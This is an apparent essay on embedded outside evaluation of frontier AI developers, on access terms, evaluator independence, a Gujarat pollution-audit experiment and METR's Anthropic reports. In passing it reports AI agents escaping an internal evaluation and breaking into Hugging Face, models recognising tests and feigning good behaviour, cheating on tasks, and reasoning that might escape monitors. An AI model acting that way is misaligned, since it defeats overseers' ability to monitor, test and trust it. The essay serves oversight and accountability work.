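*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, and show how the system would behave in practice. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access, but the paper does not settle when auditors need those stronger forms.

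The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because what evaluators need to see depends on the claim they are testing. To find out whether a product overcharges customers, they should test the product, and access to the weights would add little. For claims about hidden abilities or the effects of training, outputs alone are weak evidence, and they have become weaker since 2024 because models now often recognise tests. Anthropic's experiments in suppressing that recognition required access to the model's internal activity.

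The black-box paper has three authors who worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for developers and so benefits if deeper access becomes normal. That is a reason to read its policy advice with some care, but it doesn't affect the point about the 12-character code.

### Leaks, trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reason to hesitate, since anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Casper and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers and letting auditors run their analyses remotely, or bringing auditors to a secure room on site. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Even with remote access, some combinations of internal data could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so developers and auditors need a way to settle disputes about particular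 requests.

Attackers target evaluators too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier that year and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Incidents like these are a reason to have evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment rather than send them files.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators remember what they saw even if they leave the laptop behind. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that AI companies worry about embedded evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater risk, since developers regularly hire from each other. But they doubt that a company could enforce its rules on outside auditors as firmly as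 on its own staff without legal support.

Evaluators need some of the information that developers keep secret. For example, an evaluator who wants to know why the refund agent pays twice after a timeout should probably look first at how the developer rewarded it during training, which a rival would also want to know. According to a person quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, such overlaps have led to disputes between evaluators and developers.

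Casper and colleagues say little about how much work it takes to give evaluators access. Someone at the developer has to set up accounts, explain the code and answer questions, and Anthropic has said that its early work with METR took significant scientific and engineering support on its side. But more access can also save effort. A developer may spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work well on its model, and an auditor who receives those settings doesn't have to repeat the search.

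### Two pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the advance of its models. As the first step of his plan, he proposed embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged the same day that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

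This went well beyond the outside testing described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which presented third-party assessments as evaluations of models, meant to confirm or add evidence to claims about their capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI had already tried something closer to embedding that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the company's internal monitoring of its agents. Reuters reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has since patched.

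"Employee-level" and "employee-like" have no agreed meaning. An employee has a company laptop, reads internal messages, asks questions over lunch and stays for years. Most importantly, an employee comes across things nobody planned to show them, while an outsider who must request every file and meeting can find only what they already know to ask for.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that the company was encouraging its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

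The evaluators could not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture (the design of the network itself). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. METR has also prevented its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing what the six evaluators are doing.

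The exclusion of customer data limits what METR can establish about real use, and the exclusion of architecture details could matter more than it seems. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators who didn't know might keep trusting the written reasoning. Anthropic has promised to share excluded information when the stakes are high, but this helps only if the people deciding whether to share it recognise that they are.

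Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the highest tier. Anthropic was also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, and was negotiating separate work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business.

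According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks evaluators of leading models need access that extends to how the company trained a model and how its safeguards work. It also wants them to have the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for instance because a model is pretending to behave well. Anthropic compared the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but conceded the comparison is imperfect.

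### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a different question to answer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation, and discussions with the responsible researchers and engineers.

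Apollo is sending six people for four months. thezvi, whose blog gives the fullest account of the terms, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess, in two stages:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion, that is, for covertly working against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
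4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Apollo needs training data, checkpoints and records of how OpenAI intervened to test the claim about training. OpenAI has promised a selection of each for the first stage. To test the claim about internal use, Apollo needs logs and a list of the behaviours OpenAI's monitors flagged. That list will omit any attempt the monitors missed, so Apollo also needs some way to search the activity they didn't flag.

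The third claim is the boldest, because a single counterexample would refute it. Four months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped an internal evaluation and broken into Hugging Face. Whether that incident is a counterexample will depend on how Apollo and OpenAI define "subversion" and "internal use", so readers of the final report should look for those definitions first.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It will receive relevant checkpoints, records of the model's actions in training and testing, and the monitoring records. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, so it can follow up anything odd without negotiating a new project. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring,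 but have not settled its scope.

For its six-week study of the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, Transluce receives the tests and their results, selected public and unreleased models, supporting documentation, and access to researchers who can provide context. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then have broader access and information about how test results affect model release decisions, which would let it also check whether OpenAI acts on the results.

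Goodfire's work is the furthest from an audit. Its interpretability researchers will study models' internal workings during training runs to help find and fix undesired behaviour. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. This work may be useful for safety, but it doesn't test a definite claim for the public's benefit.

OpenAI also controls whom the assessors can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the Apollo team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that Transluce is also limited to pre-approved researchers, and that in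 many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside teams.

The rule about contacts weakens the main advantage of talking to staff. Evaluators most need to hear from engineers who know about unrecorded incidents, but those engineers may be the least willing to raise them with the company listening.

### Broad access against narrow access

Anthropic gave one organisation broad access, while OpenAI gave four organisations narrower access. One advantage of the narrow approach is that Apollo's four claims are definite enough to test, and a team with a clear question is less likely to spend four months reading documents without direction. But a company can pass four well-designed tests and still break its promises elsewhere, and thezvi points out that none of the agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

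On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish their assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. In an October proposal for assessing the alignment of unreleased models, quoted by Mother Jones, METR said evaluators should ideally get the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee who works on such questions, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools.

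That standard is both broader and narrower than "employee-level access". An evaluator studying misbehaviour in training would get the same tools as an OpenAI researcher studying it, but not access to payroll. A developer could meet the standard without giving evaluators access to everything. By OpenAI's own account, its agreement with METR falls short. The company says in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which was for a broad survey of misalignment.

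Other critics compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said colleagues help evaluators find their blind spots. Internal messages can also help, because people often mention a problem to each other long before anyone writes an incident report.

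Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired went further and accused the company of retreating from the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three over how they had shared information with outside safety partners, so they have a grievance as well as first-hand knowledge. But the published terms support their main point, since evaluators need permission to talk to most employees and can't read the company chat, which would be unusual restrictions for an employee.

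OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects the relationships to deepen and plans to share what it learns. The company said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can use a separate process to get official statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims.

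Starting with a small pilot is sensible, but the lack of agreed standards doesn't explain the gap between the pledge and the agreements, because Anthropic faced the same lack in October and gave METR much more access. The planned second assessment with Transluce will be an early sign of whether access deepens.

### Time as part of access

Having only a week to read the files limits how much an evaluator can learn, even with access to all of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to ensure that qualified outside evaluators get adequate time as well as access and information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

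Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and two more invitations brought the total to six. They acknowledged in their report that the volume of material meant they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability were significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

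If all three were there every day, they had 18 working days between them. If each read 200 agent transcripts a day and did nothing else, they would get through 3,600 and have about a 30% chance of seeing something that occurs in one transcript in 10,000. Apollo's six people have roughly 500 working days over four months. At the same rate, they could read 100,000 transcripts and would almost certainly see it, although in practice they will spend much of that time running tests and writing.

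Investigators can cover more material by leaving the reading to AI agents, but this leads to more mistakes. It also means, awkwardly, that they rely on AI systems to find out why AI systems misbehaved. They can check a sample of the agents' work by hand, but that takes time too.

In July, before the six-day report appeared, METR set out what a fuller investigation would need. Investigators would run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported, and suggested that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

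Even an open-ended stay may not be enough if the team is small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of the METR team at Anthropic, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal reviews, incident reports and test results while also designing their own evaluations. Large banks, he noted, get whole teams of resident examiners backed by decades of established procedure. Krell still preferred the arrangement to none, and wants Anthropic to embed more evaluators as its models become more capable.

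Six people can do useful work if they choose a few questions and say which parts of the company they never reached. Adding more may also be difficult because qualified researchers are hard to hire, a problem that has little to do with Anthropic. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Even if every leading developer offered full access now, there might not be enough qualified people to use it.

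## What makes an evaluator independent

The few people qualified to evaluate a model with deep access have to get that access from the company they are assessing, which gives the company influence over them. An evaluator can depend on a developer in five ways. The developer may pay the evaluator, which is what critics usually ask about. It may also choose the evaluator, edit its report, be able to end its access, or have other business or personal ties to it.

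### Five kinds of dependence

An evaluator who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the client happy. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the embedded work that Faculty leads, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR takes no fee, but in a disclosure that NPR quotes, it said that its work with non-public models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". A larger budget could cover METR's computing time, but it couldn't secure access to unreleased models.

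A developer that chooses its own evaluator can avoid the toughest one without asking anyone to soften a report. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish unfavourable conclusions, but OpenAI picked Apollo. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company under investigation shouldn't have the final say on much of what investigators examine.

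Researchers who test a public model without an invitation don't need its developer to select, pay or approve them. The developer can still close their accounts, and fear of such bans had a "chilling effect" on testing in 2024, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. Invited evaluators have more to lose because a company that dislikes their report can decline to invite them back, and no law required developers to admit them when NPR examined the field in autumn 2026.

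An evaluator's control over what it publishes can vary by client. SecureBio told the public how little time OpenAI had given it to test GPT-6 Astra, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of Anthropic's risk report.

Other ties are the hardest to list in full. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the company may reasonably expect another offer.

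None of this proves that any evaluator has softened a finding. METR relied on Anthropic for non-public material when it wrote its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and still concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. But readers see only the criticism that evaluators publish. To find out how much evaluators hold back, someone would have to compare their reports with separate measurements of the same things, then change the terms they work under and compare again, as four economists have done with pollution auditors.

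### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit a report from an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's chimneys and wastewater, and sends the readings to the state regulator. The High Court of Gujarat created the system in 1996 with several protections against cheating, but each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Under the protections, audit teams must be recertified every two years, a firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certification.

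Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and randomly placed about half of them under a reformed system. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant, then about $900, which covered the average cost of the work and a small profit. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees. This was well below the estimated cost of taking the readings, which suggests that auditors often hadn't taken them all.
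3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. The researchers called these repeat visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, with the backchecks as the measure of accuracy.

Towards the end of the second year, the team also ran backchecks on a sample of plants in the ordinary system, whose auditors didn't know that their readings could be backchecked. Auditors in the ordinary system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boilers), but 59% of the backcheck readings were above it.

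| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit, compared with backchecks (all pollutants) | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still reported far more readings just under the particulate limit than the backchecks found.

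Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported readings as compliant 18 percentage points less often at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement can't have come just from signing up firms that were already more honest.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average). The drop came mostly from wastewater and from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases. The size of the average drop also depends on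 a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

Every plant in the reformed group received all the reforms, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a side payment from the plant, and without random assignment, auditors could still get work by being known as lenient. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own, because the pollution levels auditors reported jumped just when it began. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

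### How far it carries over to AI

The most useful finding for AI is that the same audit firms reported differently when the terms of their work changed. Gujarat already had certification, rotation and penalties on paper, but these did little good while plants could choose a lenient auditor. A code of conduct for AI evaluators could fail in the same way if developers still choose and pay the evaluators.

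Backchecks would be harder to copy. The auditors and backcheckers in Gujarat used the same technology and standard procedures, so a consistent gap between their readings was good evidence of false reporting. AI evaluators have no agreed procedure. As fathomai points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the same input can produce different outputs depending on the model's version, its settings or chance, and an evaluator's whole method depends on the access it gets. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating. If two honest teams had chosen different rules, one of them would have lost any bonus for matching the backcheck.

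A second team could already check simpler findings. If an evaluator runs a refund agent 300 times and reports no unapproved payments, a second team can rerun 60 of the cases and recount the payments in all 300 saved ledgers. This kind of recount isn't possible for a judgment about whether training encouraged a model to work against its developer.

Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample, and more wanted to join the reformed system than the researchers could use. The world's few dozen AI evaluation organisations specialise in different things, so perhaps two or three could take on a particular question. Evaluators also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this learning problem for financial audits and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. They add that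 auditors in a small market have more of a reputation to protect, but think recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

Many auditors in Gujarat charged less for a report than an honest audit would have cost them, which gave them a reason to invent results. A nonprofit that lives on donations doesn't have that reason, and is more likely to be too cautious. It might drop a finding it could have defended, or choose a milder word, and a backcheck of its numbers wouldn't catch either.

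The drop in pollution may be the result least likely to carry over to AI. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off utilities at roughly one in ten of the plants that submitted audits, so owners had reason to fear an accurate report. In the US, by contrast, the main commitment to outside evaluation of AI is a voluntary White House accord from September 2026, which did not specify how reviews should work, according to Reuters. Better terms for evaluators might well make reports on AI more accurate without changing how developers behave.

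### The researchers' letter and AEF-1

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, was among them, and the number of signatories later passed 200. AFP quotes their minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

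- No frontier AI company owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

The signatories also want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation, according to Reuters.

These conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. But an auditor in the Gujarat experiment could collect the same fee for a harsh report as for a mild one and still know that the harsh one might lose them next year's contract. The conditions would also have to cover renewal, for example by fixing the length of the contract in advance and letting someone other than the developer decide whether to renew it.

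Evaluators have also written their own standard. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" and lists questions about how an evaluation took place and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily.

SecureBio's disclosure about its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra shows how the AEF-1 standard can help readers judge a result. According to NPR, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days under the standard. OpenAI agreed to five, SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, and it then received four. A reader who knows this can give a clean result less weight. But the standard didn't get SecureBio any extra time, and if SecureBio had refused the work on principle, the public would have had no result from it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers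 "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal duty to admit evaluators would change this.

### Other ways to pay

An evaluator can raise large sums without charging developers, as METR has done with $71 million in pledges. The donors include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Other donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and has long worried about AI.

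METR's success is a poor guide to what other evaluators could raise. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropy "unpredictable and insufficient" for funding the whole field. It proposes that the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum get it started. Anthropic also says money for this work should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

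If developers pay into a shared pool, an evaluator that criticises one of them doesn't lose its whole income. But the contributors might all dislike the same finding, for instance that none of them can reliably monitor their agents. If an industry body both collects the fees and picks the evaluators, developers still control the evaluators as a group. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show whether an industry-funded pool can stay neutral, because the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves.

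With government funding, evaluators would no longer need developers' fees, but they would still need access to developers' models. UK AISI and CAISI are publicly funded but still rely on developers' cooperation to test models before release. A government can also lose interest in an institute or dislike its findings. No country has tried the closest AI equivalent to the Gujarat reform, which would probably combine a compulsory levy on developers, a body outside the industry to assign evaluators, and a legal right of entry.

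### David Sacks's criticism of METR

METR receives no fees from developers but still faces questions about its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has objected to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That is a good answer to a charge that Anthropic funds METR, but it doesn't address the ties to investors.

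Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a more detailed version of the charge, from the Substack author Kevin Bass. Bass claims that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund philanthropic organisations that support METR. Protos says it has not checked the claim. Moskovitz has said his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass names, has said the shares did not literally go there.

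Even if the money did flow that way, its effect on METR would be hard to predict. A donor with Anthropic shares might gain from a reassuring report, while a donor who fears AI might welcome an alarming one. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, which is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that METR tells Anthropic what it wants to hear.

In October 2025, while still at the White House, Sacks accused one of Anthropic's founders of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation, as Albergotti (2025) recounts in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. That dispute is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

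METR has disclosed some of its personal ties to AI company staff. It works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some staff of AI companies, and some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills it needs against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Since METR can't avoid such ties altogether, it would help readers to know which of its six people inside Anthropic have them, and whether those people worked on the findings about their friends' teams.

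### Who has the last word on a report

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators publish freely. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

In October, Reuters reported that the private negotiations had gone differently. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. One of the two said the companies had also discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed, according to one person.

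Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may say whether it made major redactions.

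The replies contradict the report less than they first seem to. Anthropic didn't deny seeking control in some of its talks, and one of the three tiers it announced a week later requires evaluators to get the company's approval before publishing. OpenAI's reply doesn't specify how much information the company considers confidential. Reuters also saw an existing contract between a developer and an evaluator under which the evaluator can't publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but they are more troublesome here because the confidential information may be the evidence that a model is dangerous.

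The terms Apollo agreed with OpenAI in November are more precise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for something to be removed simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish a fact it learned from employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to do so, Apollo can tell its readers and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom in one respect because, according to thezvi, it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

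Evaluators may also hold back without any clause requiring it. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that while drafting, editing and redacting, they had worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this had shaped their judgment.

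This worry was reasonable, and the two organisations deserve credit for admitting it. It shows how a developer's control over access can influence a report even when the evaluator takes no fee and the developer doesn't control the conclusions. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. The three safety researchers who criticised OpenAI's November agreements, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had lost their jobs there in early October. Balesni says he, like Korbak, was involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

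Korbak says OpenAI told him that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for spending months warning colleagues that they were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the three researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

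OpenAI, however, said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but it did not say publicly what else the three had done.

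Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. Both could be true, since an employee can break a rule about sensitive files while doing safety work in good faith. OpenAI has a fair case that its staff shouldn't decide on their own what leaves the company, and it may have legal reasons for not publishing details.

Whichever account is true, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outside researchers. If Korbak is right that he got no details, his successor cannot know which message to METR would go too far. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and support open discussion with them. OpenAI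 said it agreed with those recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to reduce its work with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the worst of what they feared didn't happen. But the published terms still don't include the protection from retaliation requested in the September letter.

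## What the public can check after an evaluation

Even if an evaluator has deep access, sources who speak openly and no ties to the developer, readers can't check its findings from the report alone. Suppose it tests the developer's claim about the refund agent and reports no unapproved payments in 300 runs. Whether a shop owner can check this result herself depends on what else the evaluator and the developer make public.

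### From checked to checkable

The evaluator can publish its method. If the shop owner learns that all 300 refunds were below $500, she can see that none needed approval, so the clean result isn't evidence for the claim. Another team could also repeat the test on the public version of the agent. But readers can't tell from a published method whether the evaluator followed it or counted correctly.

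Readers need the 300 payment ledgers to check the count. Even careful organisations make small mistakes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as negative. This would have been hard to notice from the summary alone. Published ledgers can still mislead readers if somebody chose which ones to release.

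If some evidence has to stay secret, the evaluator can disclose that it has been left out. In its report on agents inside four AI companies in early 2026, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Readers learn from this that the published argument is more or less complete.

An attestation covers facts that the evaluator could not check or publish. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an early, similar practice. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. The facts still come from the developer, but an attestation adds a specific statement that a former employee or a leaked document could later contradict, with consequences for whoever signed it. "The model we gave METR is the one we released" is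 specific enough to be contradicted in this way, unlike "we take safety seriously".

A finding is more credible when several evaluators reach it, provided their errors are independent. Suppose two teams each have a 10% chance of missing a serious fault in the agent. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If both rely on a log from the developer that has a 5% chance of omitting the fault, that chance rises to about 6%. Even with ten more teams reading the same log, the chance that all of them miss the fault would be at least 5%.

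### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports about Anthropic. In the first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR tried to measure how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready.

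Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training, computing power and headcount. It has since embedded a separate team of six at the company.

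METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. It found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

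A ratio like this depends heavily on the rate in the denominator. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If normal progress in the example were 12 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would give a ratio of 1.6. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate overall improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

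METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices of method, and 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for this lower figure, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR deserves credit for publishing the 1.4, which gives readers reason to be less confident in the 1.9.

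METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power a company uses to train its models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. Staff suggested a much larger effect in informal Slack polls, where users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

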